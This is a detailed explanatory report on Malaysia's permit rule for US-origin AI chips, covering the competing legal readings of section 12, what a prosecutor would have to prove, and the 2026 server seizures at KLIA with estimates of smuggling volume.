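MITI gave the strictest version of the rule in its press announcement, which said that "all exports, tranships and transits" of high-performance AI chips of US origin were subject to a permit. But the next sentence said section 12 applies when a shipper knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the item "will be misused, or used for a restricted activity". The Act has no general category of misuse, so even that sentence makes the control sound wider than it is.

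The industry guideline is a little milder, because every shipment of controlled chips needs an assessment but some may not need a permit. Anyone whose product meets the Annex I specification should send the form, whatever the product is for, and the STS then decides whether a permit is necessary.

The directive itself has the narrowest requirement. In paragraph 3, MITI requires 30 days' notice only if the shipper knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are intended for a restricted activity. The Johor company has no such knowledge or suspicion about its hospital group, so paragraph 3, read literally, doesn't require it to give notice.

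Paragraph 5 seems to cover the same shippers as paragraph 3, although in it MITI requires "any person" who intends to export the chips to apply for a permit and doesn't repeat the condition about knowledge. The person applies after the authority has decided whether to allow the shipment, and the authority has nothing to decide until someone notifies it.

### The case for the narrow reading

Rahmat Lim wrote in August 2025 that, on a plain reading of the condition in paragraph 3, a person does not have to notify the STS if they neither know of nor have reasonable grounds to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The firm advised clients to submit the form when a product meets the specification *and* the shipment may involve a restricted activity. It also warned that MITI might still insist on notice in every case.

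Baker McKenzie likewise thinks that possible involvement in weapons of mass destruction is what triggers the directive. If so, the firm says, it is unclear how closely MITI will examine exports for other purposes, including sales to Chinese technology companies that want the chips for AI applications. The US government was most worried about those sales.

The best argument for this reading is that only the Act can create the offence. The bill lets the Controller issue directives on how companies screen their exports, but not extend a criminal prohibition beyond the terms of section 12. A press statement has even less legal weight than a directive. The bill's long title also describes a law about strategic items and activities that help build weapons of mass destruction, and a commercial chatbot is neither.

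MITI's use of section 12 for other goods supports the same conclusion. In December 2024 the STS issued a directive on ball bearings with an almost identical test. It covered four broad customs codes that include the ordinary bearings found in cars and washing machines. If being named in a directive were enough to require notice, Malaysian exporters would have had to give the ministry a month's notice of nearly every shipment of bearings, which MITI can hardly have intended.

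### The case for the broad reading

The best argument on the other side rests on words in section 12 that neither firm discusses. Under the bill, a person must also give notice if he "is informed by the relevant Authority" that an unlisted item will or may serve a restricted activity. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, the ministry's summary of the law, lists this as a separate trigger, alongside knowledge and reason to believe. The Controller is one of the relevant authorities, and he states in the directive that advanced AI chips "may be used in a restricted activity". On this view, the Controller has informed every exporter, so each must give notice whatever it believes about its own customer.

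This would explain why MITI called the directive a "declaration" of unlisted items, and it would make the three documents much more consistent. It would also give MITI a rule that works, because a shipper who knows that its customer builds missiles is unlikely to email the ministry about it, whereas a requirement that applies to every controlled chip lets officials make their own checks.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, paragraph 3 of the directive mentions only knowledge and suspicion, so it omits the trigger MITI would need if it wanted to rely on having informed exporters. Second, the argument is circular. Every unlisted item is by definition one that "may be used in a restricted activity", so telling exporters that a chip could serve such an activity tells them only that it is an unlisted item. Section 12 makes more sense if the authority has to say something about a particular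 shipment, customer or pattern of trade.

Official practice supports the broad reading more than the text does. In the guideline, the warning to freight forwarders and the press statement, the chip's performance is the deciding factor. *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore company, or its Malaysian affiliate, and whether the transactions complied with the rules. A deputy minister then told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026), but neither statement settles what makes a re-export illegal.

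Some lawyers have presented both versions. DNH, a Malaysian firm, told clients that all exports of US-origin chips now require a permit, then described the condition about knowledge in the next paragraphs without reconciling the two.

The narrow reading is stronger in a criminal court, which would have to start from the words of the Act and would be slow to convict someone on the basis of a guideline. But the broad reading better reflects what officials expect, so a careful shipper will file the form whichever reading is correct. Filing takes a month and some paperwork, while a company that guesses wrong about the law risks a fine of up to RM20 million.

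### What Malaysia told the World Trade Organization

Malaysia's July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization describes the chip measure as "non-automatic licensing" for unlisted strategic goods. In trade law, licensing is non-automatic when officials have discretion to refuse. WTO records show that Malaysia justified the measure under the security exception and the exception for protecting human, animal or plant life or health.

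The phrase is weak support for the broad reading, even though a licensing system normally applies to everyone who trades in the product. WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026) shows that Malaysia used the same label for bearings on the same day, although the original bearings directive also had a knowledge test. In WTO's *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023), Malaysia also used the label for goods on the Strategic Items List, which always need a permit. So the label describes how officials treat an application once they have it, and is very little guide to who must apply. In any case, a trade notification couldn't widen a Malaysian criminal offence.

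### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

Suppose the Johor company sells its servers to a chatbot developer in Shenzhen and never sends the form. It labels the crates as computer parts, and customs officers find them at the airport.

On either reading, the prosecutor would have to show that the chips meet the Annex I thresholds, that the company exported them, and that it gave no notice 30 days beforehand. Section 12A, added in 2017, makes the export easier to prove. According to Conventus Law, goods now count as exported once customs has cleared them for export or once they are aboard a conveyance that is about to depart. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that its crates never left the ground. The Public Prosecutor must also bring the case or consent to it in writing.

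On the broad reading, the prosecutor would then need to show only that the Controller had informed the company about the chips. Publishing the directive on a website might be enough, though a defence lawyer could argue that a person is "informed" only when the message reaches him. That argument would be difficult to make for someone who had attended an STS workshop.

The prosecutor's task would be much harder under the narrow reading, which also requires showing that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the chips would or might serve a restricted activity. The false label suggests that the company knew it was doing something unlawful, which could bring the heavier penalty. But it doesn't prove the link to a restricted activity, because a company might hide servers from customs merely to evade American law. Evidence about the buyer would matter far more. If the chatbot developer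 made only chatbots, the section 12 charge would probably fail.

A prosecution would be more likely to succeed if the buyer had ties to a weapons programme. Dealings with people engaged in weapons work count as a restricted activity, so selling servers to a missile institute could qualify even if the institute wanted them to run its payroll. The words "reason to believe" also let a prosecutor rely on what a sensible trader would have concluded from the facts. Ignoring a shell company or an implausibly large order could count against the shipper, especially as MITI has listed both as warning signs.

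On either reading, two details of the drafting could make prosecution harder. Section 12(1) of the bill mentions only *export*, while MITI's directive also covers transhipment and transit. A prosecutor could argue that loading any goods onto an outbound aircraft counts as export, but that argument could be harder to apply to cargo that customs stops before it is reloaded. The bill also ties the penalties to the duty to notify, and has no separate offence of exporting unlisted goods without a permit, except to listed end users. When customs officers say that a shipment had no permit, the charge under section 12 would still have to be that the shipper gave no notice when the law required it.

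Prosecutors may be able to avoid the dispute about knowledge by charging a false declaration instead, if the paperwork was false. They could also check whether a server was already on the Strategic Items List for another reason, since a listed item needs a permit whatever its use. The list includes high-performance computers under code 4A003, and Baker McKenzie warned that some AI hardware might already meet its specifications.

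### Has Malaysia moved the chips to the Strategic Items List?

MITI was considering adding the chips to the list when it announced the rule. In April 2026, it still described the June 2025 revision, which left the chips out, as the list's latest amendment. Malaysia still described the chips as unlisted in its July 2026 notification to the WTO, and no public notice since then shows that it has added them.

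If the chips were listed, a prosecutor would have to prove only what the goods were and that the accused exported, transhipped or brought them in transit without a permit. The prosecutor would not need to show what the shipper believed about weapons. The maximum penalties would stay the same, because the Act sets the same ones for exporting listed civilian goods without a permit as for breaching section 12.

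MITI hasn't explained the delay. The minister can easily add items through an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal, and did so for other goods in 2025. MITI may be cautious because a listed chip would need a permit on every journey, including transhipments that only change planes in Malaysia, and the STS could no longer let a shipment through after reading the form.

In January 2025, before the chip rule existed, MITI consulted companies on amendments to the STA that would make it easier to list goods and prosecute offences. The amendments would let the ministry update the list by simple notification. They would also let officials with technical training testify as "strategic trade experts" and classify goods from documents, without testing them. Classifying from documents would suit AI chips, because their status depends on figures in a datasheet. MITI hoped to bring the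 changes into force on 1 January 2026 if the legislation was ready.

No Malaysian court has publicly ruled on whether section 12 covers every shipment of advanced AI chips. Until one does, or the minister lists the chips, a shipper accused of failing to give notice can argue that it had no duty to do so.

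## How was the rule enforced before October 2026?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, Malaysian customs announced one seizure under the chip rule. In June 2026, officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport (KLIA) and detained one person, but no charges appear to have become public. Police were also running a wider investigation into chip diversion, opened three months before the rule existed. MITI has published no figures on the notices it receives or the permits it grants, so most of what is known about enforcement comes from these two cases.

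### Who enforces the rule, and with what powers?

MITI decides which shipments to allow, and customs and police carry out searches. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* gives the Strategic Trade Controller "general direction and control" of the officers who enforce the Act. The Controller, a MITI official, can therefore direct customs officers on a chip case even though they belong to another department.

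Besides searching and seizing without a warrant, officers can make arrests, search aircraft and vehicles, access computer data, intercept communications and question witnesses. The powers over data and communications could matter most in a chip case, because evidence of who ordered the servers and what they wanted them for is more likely to be in emails and payment records than in the shipment itself.

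The bill also covers acts outside Malaysia by people of any nationality, so prosecutors could charge an organiser who never entered the country, if Malaysia could take them into custody. The state can keep seized goods even if it prosecutes nobody, so a smuggler may still lose a shipment worth millions of dollars.

### How cargo moves through the airport's free commercial zone

Airport officers first learn of a consignment from its paperwork, which includes an air waybill with the shipper's brief description of the contents. A local forwarder or agent usually handles the documents for the next flight. For exports, the *Customs Act 1967* (Parliament of Malaysia, 1967) requires even a provisional declaration to give a "full and true account" of the number, description, quantity, weight, value and destination of the goods. Officers can't open every crate at a busy airport, so smugglers avoid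 inspection mainly by describing the goods as something unremarkable.

Customs can still inspect goods inside the zone. A 2019 amendment to the Free Zones Act lets senior customs officers enter any premises in a zone where someone is doing business. They can examine, seize or detain goods, take samples, copy documents and demand answers. LHAG's *Trade Customs e Alert* (2019), a briefing from a Malaysian law firm, called this a significant change and advised businesses to learn the limits of the power in case officers abused it. Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2020* (2020) went further by giving senior customs officers, from a date the minister chooses, all the powers of a police officer when they enforce free-zone law.

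A local agent can't escape these laws by saying that the cargo belongs to a foreign client. Parliament of Malaysia's *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2019* (2019) defines the "owner" of goods to include an agent, a consignee and anyone in possession of them. The STA bill defines the word in nearly the same way. A Malaysian forwarder may therefore count as the owner of a server it never bought.

Inspection also depends on the honesty of customs officers. The Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission once arrested 14 people, including six customs officers, on suspicion of helping a vape-smuggling ring at the airport's cargo centre, according to The Sun's *MACC busts KLIA vape smuggling syndicate, 14 arrested, RM8m tax loss*. Nobody has publicly made a similar allegation about the chip cases.

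### Which other charges could prosecutors bring?

Prosecutors could bring charges under the Customs Act instead of the STA. Section 133 makes it an offence to sign an untrue declaration, and section 135 covers smuggling.

Customs has used the second in the same zone. In August 2025 officers found 464,000 cigarettes in a warehouse there, shipped under two airway bills as "courier bags". The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025) reports that customs opened an investigation under section 135(1)(a), which covers people concerned in importing or exporting "prohibited" or "uncustomed" goods. Cigarettes fit easily because the importer owes duty on them. Servers that are only passing through fit less obviously, and a prosecutor would have to explain whether they were prohibited or uncustomed.

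A false-declaration charge would be simpler, because the prosecutor would need to prove only that the description was untrue. The defence could still contest that if the description was vague. "Computer components", the label in the June case, could plausibly describe a server. A forwarder might also say that it copied its client's description.

### The investigation that police opened in April 2025

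In February 2025, Singapore began investigating a suspected fraud in which someone had allegedly lied about the final destination of servers with Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the Singaporean authorities said they did not know whether they had stayed there. On 4 March, MITI said the Malaysian government was looking into whether anyone had broken local law, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia, US, Singapore to address trade involving US-sanctioned chips* (2025). Within two weeks the ministry had ruled out a breach of the STA, but officials were still considering other laws, as The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) reports.

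Police nevertheless opened a case under the STA the following month. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail disclosed this on 14 November 2026, when reporters asked him about a scandal at Nvidia. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) quotes him confirming that police had opened an investigation paper, the file for a formal criminal inquiry, "as early as April 2025". He said they acted as soon as the United States alleged that proxy companies in Malaysia were obtaining chips illicitly and that the country was a transit hub.

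MITI leads the investigation through a committee under the STA that Saifuddin called STAC. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) lists the other members as the police, customs, the communications commission, the Inland Revenue Board and Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank. The bill does not name the last two as enforcement agencies. Their presence suggests that investigators want to trace payments, since a shell company that buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers should leave bank and tax records.

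It is less clear what offence the police suspected. AI chips weren't on Malaysia's control list in April 2025, and the directive came three months later. On 18 June, after the police had opened their file, MITI said that servers with Nvidia AI chips "are not classified as controlled items" under the STA, in a statement carried by The Vibes' *Zero tolerance* (2025). The ministry was responding to reports that Chinese companies were using such servers in Malaysia to train AI models.

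The two positions are compatible. Police could use the catch-all control in section 12 without any directive if they suspected a link to weapons. They could also check whether someone had sent goods to a listed end user, or whether a particular server was controlled for another reason, such as its encryption. But these grounds are all narrow. Anyone who sent ordinary commercial AI servers to China before 14 July 2025 probably broke American law but not the STA. Malaysia's constitution bars punishment under a criminal rule made after the act, so the new rule can't have made the police's original case much easier.

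Nineteen months after the file was opened, Saifuddin would not say whether police had found evidence to support the American allegations. He called the inquiry "very complex" and said police had kept MITI informed. The United States had complained through MITI, so MITI was responsible for reporting back, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). A day earlier, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had said that Malaysia had received no formal request from the United States or Singapore. Both statements may be accurate, because Anwar was talking about one company, Megaspeed, while Saifuddin was describing wider allegations from 2025.

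In 2025, Malaysia separately investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country. The inquiry found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, The Straits Times reported.

### The seizure of 5 June 2026

At about 4.30 pm on 5 June, customs officers inspecting the free commercial zone at KLIA found 72 servers that had arrived by air. The customs department did not announce the find until 26 June, when its director at the airport, Zulkifli Muhammad, held a press conference at the cargo customs complex.

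Zulkifli said a syndicate had flown the servers in from one Asian country and planned to send them to another, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil*. He said the syndicate had no permit and had declared the servers as computer components to avoid detection. He did not name either country. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) points out that he also did not identify the syndicate or the maker of the chips. Much of the coverage mentioned China, because American policy is aimed at China, but customs did not say the servers were going there.

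He also said the syndicate had used Malaysia as a transit point so that the shipment would meet no restrictions on the way to its final destination. The method works because officials in the first country see a shipment to Malaysia, which generally needed no American licence in June 2026. Once the crates are in Kuala Lumpur, an agent books a second flight under a harmless description. Officials at the final destination may have no reason to object, so Malaysian customs is the last authority likely to stop the goods.

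Customs valued the servers at RM52.92 million ($12.93 million in The Standard's conversion), or about $180,000 per server. The valuation includes duties and taxes, which cargo that only passes through a free zone doesn't normally incur, so the servers themselves were worth somewhat less. The chips can't be identified from the price without knowing how many each server held.

After his department had held the servers for three weeks, Zulkifli still said only that they were "believed to be subject to" the STA's controls on unlisted items and restricted activities. Officers can read a model number off a server in minutes, but linking the server to a restricted activity is harder, and Zulkifli offered no evidence of a link. He also reminded traders of the 30-day notice without mentioning any condition about what they know, so customs was evidently working from the broad reading.

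The officers found the servers in the zone before anyone had loaded them onto the second aircraft. Section 12 of the bill mentions only export, so prosecutors might have to charge attempted export if customs had not yet cleared the servers for departure.

The Next Web said the seizure showed that the controls "have teeth". The seizure does show that customs officers were willing to treat undeclared AI servers as contraband, which they had no clear basis for doing a year earlier. It is weaker evidence about the permit system, because the shipper seems never to have approached the STS. Customs has not said whether a tip-off, a foreign government or a routine check led officers to the crates. If it was a tip-off, the seizure shows little about how many other shipments a routine check would catch.

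### What happened to the person detained?

Customs had detained one suspect by 26 June, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA*, and was investigating under section 12. It had also called in a Malaysian company that facilitated the shipment. The reports don't make clear whether the suspect worked for that company, and customs didn't give the suspect's name, nationality or role.

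Nothing more about the suspect seems to have become public. In late October, customs mentioned the June case again and said it suspected the same network of a later shipment and at least five cases in all. Neither the Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), nor the Associated Press report in Fortune mentions a charge or trial over the June servers.

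The suspect is unlikely to have spent those months in custody without a charge, because under ordinary Malaysian criminal procedure a magistrate can extend detention during an investigation only by days. Customs has probably released the suspect and is still investigating. Alternatively, prosecutors may have filed a charge that the press missed, or the case may have ended in an out-of-court payment, which the law allows if the suspect acted without intent or knowledge. Such a payment avoids a trial, so the courts would not get to decide what section 12 means.

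No conviction under the rule was publicly known by early December 2026, although five months is not long for a smuggling investigation that crosses at least three countries. How well the rule deters smuggling depends partly on whether people go to prison.

### Were there other cases?

No other Malaysian seizure of AI chips between July 2025 and September 2026 has been made public with a date and a description, though there were probably some. Customs mentioned five cases in October, including the June and October seizures, which leaves at least three that it has not described. Those may have happened before or after the rule began. Customs declined to give details while it was investigating.

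In August 2025, a few weeks after the rule took effect, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from a company in El Monte, California, through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. The charges suggest that smugglers were using this route, but the case enforced American law rather than Malaysia's permit rule.

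Customs also made other seizures in the same zone. On 10 June, five days after finding the servers, officers opened six boxes and found 4,760 vape cartridges hidden in computer casings. The cartridges held liquid containing methamphetamine. Chips are one of many things officers look for in this cargo, and false descriptions are common in all of it.

### Why are there no permit figures?

MITI has not published how many assessment forms the STS has received since July 2025, or how many permits it has granted or refused for AI chips. Under MITI's guideline, the STS emails its decisions to applicants, so they leave no public record. The Controller gave a running total of permits for the whole STA in 2017, so the ministry does count them, and it could presumably release a figure for chips without naming any company.

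Those figures would help settle several questions that seizures can't, including how MITI applies its own rule. The June seizure is consistent with the STS having received many forms or only a few. If it had received 500 and required permits for 20 of those shipments, companies would be following the broad reading and officials would be letting most of the shipments leave without a permit. If it had received five, either very few chips leave Malaysia lawfully or most shippers don't think they have to give notice.

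Data on refusals, especially by destination, would also help show whether Malaysia runs an independent control or mainly checks for American paperwork. A permit application must normally include an American re-export licence, so MITI may rarely have to refuse a sale to China on its own judgement. Evidence that it had refused shipments Washington had approved, or approved some that needed no American licence, would suggest an independent control.

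MITI requires no permit to import AI chips, so even with complete export permit figures it could not find missing servers by comparing imports with exports. Investigators have to reconstruct the movements from customs declarations, which a smuggler will have falsified, or by visiting data centres and counting machines. The review of past shipments that Alhadjri and Zain reported in November 2026 will need these other sources, because the ministry's permit records were evidently not enough.

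## What was seized in October 2026, and what is known about it?

On 15 October 2026 customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free commercial zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport (KLIA) and found 30 servers, which they say contain advanced AI chips. Customs now holds the servers. Nearly everything else public about the case comes from customs at an early stage of its investigation, including the claims of a missing permit, a false description and a syndicate behind it. Customs has not named the chips, their maker, the sender, the buyer or the two countries involved.

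### From the inspection to the announcement

The inspection took place at about 11.30 am, according to Popular AI, a newsletter that summarised reports by Bernama and Malay Mail. All 30 servers had arrived from another Asian country under a single air waybill. Splitting them into smaller shipments would have limited the sender's loss if officers found one.

Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, announced the find to reporters on 28 October, 13 days after the seizure. The delay was not unusual, since customs had waited three weeks to announce the June seizure and, by the dates in The Star, eight weeks to announce the cigarettes that officers found in the same zone in August 2025.

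Aspalila's department valued the cargo at RM49.5 million, which converts to US$12.1 million. Fortune's figure of US$12.2 million comes from the Associated Press, which rounded the value up to RM50 million before converting it. AsiaOne's headline figure of $15.5 million is in Singapore dollars.

Customs had also called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment, to assist the investigation, which is not an accusation. Aspalila did not name the firm. Popular AI reported that officers had arrested nobody by the time she spoke. In June, by contrast, customs had detained one suspect before its press conference.

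### What customs alleges and what it has withheld

| Matter | Customs' account | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 30 servers containing advanced AI chips | The model, the maker and the number of chips in each server |
| Paperwork | One air waybill and a false description of the goods as electrical or electronic components | The shipper and consignee on the waybill, and who wrote the description |
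| Permission | The onward shipment needed a permit and had none | Whether anyone had notified the Strategic Trade Secretariat (STS) |
| Route | From one Asian country to another through Malaysia | Both countries |
| People | A suspected syndicate, and a Malaysian firm that facilitated the shipment | All names, including the sender and the buyer |

The number of servers is hard to dispute, because officers can count them. A model number should also make it easy to establish whether the chips meet the thresholds in Annex I, but customs hasn't published one. Servers and their processors also carry serial numbers, which a manufacturer can often use to trace the first buyer. Investigators may be withholding the model and maker while they trace the buyer.

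The Associated Press reported the false description as "electric components" and Reuters as "electronic components". The difference may only be due to translation, though a court would need the exact words. Both labels are less accurate than June's "computer components", because a complete server is a computer, and customs tariffs classify computers separately from loose electronic parts. A charge of false declaration therefore looks somewhat stronger in October than in June.

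The permit allegation is less straightforward. Aspalila said that the re-export required a permit, but under MITI's procedure the STS decides this after reading an assessment form, and a shipper who disguised the cargo is unlikely to have submitted one. So customs is probably alleging that nobody gave notice. Whether the law required notice depends on the disputed knowledge test in section 12.

Malay Mail described the chips in a 28 October headline as having potential military uses. Potential military use doesn't satisfy the test by itself, because the test concerns weapons of mass destruction and almost any fast processor could do military work. Customs has not publicly linked the buyer to such weapons.

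### Was the cargo going to China?

No official has named China as the destination. Aspalila declined to name the country the servers came from or the one they were going to. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) is one of the few reports to state plainly that neither was named.

The Associated Press and Reuters both explained that Malaysia had introduced its rule under American pressure to keep chips from China, and Fortune repeated this in its summary. That background is accurate, but it isn't evidence that these 30 servers were bound for China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* ran with a picture supplied by Nvidia, although customs had not named the maker.

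There are still good reasons to suspect that China was the destination. Companies there can't freely buy the best processors and may pay a premium to get them another way. In August 2025, US prosecutors alleged smuggling to China that ran partly through Malaysia. Two months later, the US senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion". He linked the diversion to the growth of China's AI industry, but credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down.

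If customs is right that the cargo was disguised, the buyer was probably somewhere that needed an American licence. The best argument for this is that a company in Japan or Taiwan can ordinarily buy advanced servers without one, so it would have little reason to bring them in through Kuala Lumpur under a false description.

But China isn't the only such place in Asia. Shipments to Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have also needed American licences since 2023. The country whose name customs is withholding may also be just a stopover, since the statement refers only to the "next destination". Judging from the pattern of the trade, China is still the most likely final destination, but an invoice or booking in the investigators' files could prove that wrong.

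### Is one syndicate behind five cases?

Customs suspects that the network behind the October shipment also organised the one in June. According to Reuters, Aspalila said that at least five cases were linked to the syndicate and that the chips seized in them were worth more than RM100 million in total. The Associated Press described them as five "attempted smuggling operations". Popular AI says the October case was the fifth in 2026, which would place all five after the permit rule began.

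Most of the value is in two of the five cases. Customs valued the June cargo at RM52.92 million and the October cargo at RM49.5 million, a total of RM102.42 million. These two cargoes alone account for the "more than RM100 million" given for all five cases.

The phrase sets only a minimum, so the other three cases could have been worth any amount. But officials who quote a round number usually choose the highest one they have passed. If the true total was below RM110 million, the three undescribed cases came to less than RM7.6 million together, or about RM2.5 million each, which is about the value of one or two of the servers seized in October. A total of RM150 million would leave nearly RM48 million for the three, but Aspalila could then have given reporters a higher figure.

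Tom's Hardware put the linked seizures at $25 million. That is almost exactly RM102.42 million converted to US dollars, so it isn't evidence of a higher total.

The other three cases may account for slightly more of the combined total, because the June figure included duties and taxes that customs may have left out of that total. With a tax of 10%, for example, the June servers would have been worth about RM48.1 million and the two cargoes together RM97.6 million. The other three cases would then have to account for at least RM2.4 million. The Associated Press's wording also allows for the possibility that some of those cases involved no seizure of chips.

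Under all but the most generous of these assumptions, the three other cases were small. They could have been test shipments, single servers or incidents that officers later linked to the network. The public figures don't support the long run of large consignments that "five cases" suggests.

The similarities between the two described cases may not mean that one group was responsible. Both involved the same free zone and servers that were labelled as components and flown from one Asian country for dispatch to another. A Malaysian company helped with each. Any smuggler using this route would probably do most of the same things, because transit cargo waits in the zone and a vague label is the obvious disguise.

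A shared sender, bank account or local agent would be better evidence of a link between the cases. Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) covers the June case, in which customs sought help from a local logistics company. If the company customs called in during October was the same one, that would be a real connection, although a forwarder can serve two unrelated clients. Customs hasn't said whether it was. The syndicate remains a working theory until customs produces, in court or in public, evidence that ties the cases together. It may well have such evidence in payment records or messages.

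### What does the value per server suggest?

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each as the June ones:

| Seizure | Total value | Servers | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | RM52.92 million | 72 | RM0.74 million (about $180,000) |
| October 2026 | RM49.5 million | 30 | RM1.65 million (about $400,000) |

Taxes can't explain the gap. The June value included them, so if the October value did not, the real difference was even larger.

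Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these machines, and dealers negotiate their prices. In 2025 a new server with eight H100 processors typically cost about $250,000 to $300,000, and one with eight of the newer B200s about $400,000 to $500,000. Prices may have changed by the October 2026 seizure, so these figures are only a rough guide. Taken at face value, they suggest that the October servers were recent eight-processor machines, and that the June ones were older, second-hand or fitted with fewer chips.

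The comparison is weaker than it looks because servers hold different numbers of chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell processors, divided among 18 trays that each work as a server. The rack sold for roughly $3 million in 2025, or about $170,000 per tray, which is close to the June value. A cheaper server can therefore contain newer chips if it has four instead of eight. No public information indicates that the June cargo consisted of these trays, but the price doesn't rule it out.

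Price is also poor evidence that the rule applied. Chinese distributors reportedly sold servers with eight H20s for about $150,000 to $180,000 in 2024. The H20 falls below Malaysia's thresholds, so the June value is consistent with a server that needed no permit. The October value is well above that range, which makes a controlled chip more likely but doesn't prove it.

Customs officers normally start from the invoice, but an invoice for "electronic components" would be a poor guide to what the buyer paid, so they may have looked up a retail price or asked a dealer. A smuggler's customer might pay far more than either price, in which case both customs valuations understate what the cargoes were worth to the people moving them.

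### What led officers to the warehouse?

Customs has said only that officers found the servers during an inspection. The inspection could have been routine, prompted by a tip, or based on profiling, which selects cargo by its sender, route, weight or description.

A targeted search seems more likely than a lucky routine check. Officers had spent four months on the June case, and if the network had already appeared in four cases that year, they would have had company names, routes and labels to look for. A consignment of "components" from a familiar sender or agent would have stood out. A routine check is still possible, because warehouse inspections are common in this zone and the cigarettes in August 2025 were found during one, also under a false description on an airway bill.

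That reasoning holds only if customs noticed the resemblance to June before opening the crates. Investigators might have noticed it afterwards. A tip from a foreign government, a manufacturer or a rival smuggler also can't be ruled out, since customs would have good reason to protect the source.

### Does the cargo count as transit, transhipment or export?

Customs said the syndicate was using Malaysia as a "transit destination" and planned to re-export the servers. Kosmo's *Kastam rampas cip AI, cecair vape methamphetamine nilai RM54.1 juta* (2026), a Malay-language report on the June seizure, also described that cargo as attempted transit activity. This everyday use of "transit" doesn't settle the goods' status under the STA.

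Transit is still the best fit. If customs is right about the plan, the 30 servers were already due to leave again when they arrived, which is enough to count as transit under the Act.

Customs hasn't said where the servers' air waybill ended. Transhipment would require a through waybill, which would have shown officials in the first country the final destination that the syndicate allegedly wanted to hide. The alleged scheme would therefore have worked better if the waybill ended in Kuala Lumpur. In that case, a local agent would have booked the second flight separately, and the departure would have counted as an export.

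Whether the servers legally counted as exports could decide what prosecutors can charge, since section 12 of the original bill mentions only export. The servers were still in a warehouse, and customs hasn't said whether it had cleared them for the next flight. Clearance would have made them exports in law.

If it had not, prosecutors would face the same difficulty as in the June case. Customs stopped the cargo early, which kept the chips from leaving but may have made an offence under section 12 harder to prove.

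### What has happened since the announcement?

No arrest or charge over the 30 servers seems to have become public since the briefing on 28 October. In November, officials turned their attention to a different suspicion, that companies had imported chips for Malaysian data centres and later sent them abroad.

The trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that the ministry qualified this three days later, saying that its visits to data centres did not mean it had cleared any company and that it was still checking with customs for unlawful re-exports.

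The airport case is different because, according to customs, the October servers were never meant for a Malaysian data centre. Officials also don't appear to have linked them to Megaspeed. The two inquiries could still overlap, because the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that the authorities would review chips "brought into or routed through the country", as Alhadjri and Zain reported. That would include goods that only passed through the airport.

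Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Without evidence of a connection, those charges can't be attributed to the October seizure.

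## How much of the chip trade through Malaysia do the seizures represent?

The 102 servers that customs seized in June and October 2026 probably equal about 1% to 3% of the AI chips smuggled through Malaysia in a year, though plausible assumptions give anything from 0.3% to 7%. There is no official count, so any estimate has to combine trade statistics that weren't designed to track AI chips, researchers' models of the Chinese black market, and allegations from court cases in Singapore and the United States.

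### What do the trade statistics show?

Malaysia's published trade totals are far too broad to show how much of the chip trade the seizures represent. Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 31.2 pct year on year in first eight months* (2026) gives official figures of RM1.36 trillion in exports and RM1.16 trillion in imports for January to August 2026. The two seizures were worth RM102 million together, less than a ten-thousandth of those imports. In its monthly headlines, the Department of Statistics Malaysia groups servers with all other electrical and electronic products. Exports of that group to Singapore fell by RM2.2 billion in December 2025 compared with a year earlier. That drop is more than 20 times the value of both seizures, and the headline figures don't show whether servers contributed to it.

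Tariff codes are more detailed. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, uses codes 854231 and 847180 as proxies for AI chips and servers, respectively. The first covers all processors and controllers, including the cheap ones in household appliances. The second is a residual category for data-processing units, and exporters may put an AI server under a different code in heading 8471, which also covers laptops. A processor mounted on a board may count as a computer part instead. None of these codes records a chip's performance, so a server full of controlled H100s can appear under the same code as one full of H20s, which Malaysia doesn't control.

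It is also easy to pick the wrong customs code. Topease's *Malaysia Trade Analysis 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists "integrated circuits" as Malaysia's largest import in the first half of 2026, at $19.49 billion. The code it gives, 854232, is for memory chips, which fall outside the permit rule when shipped separately.

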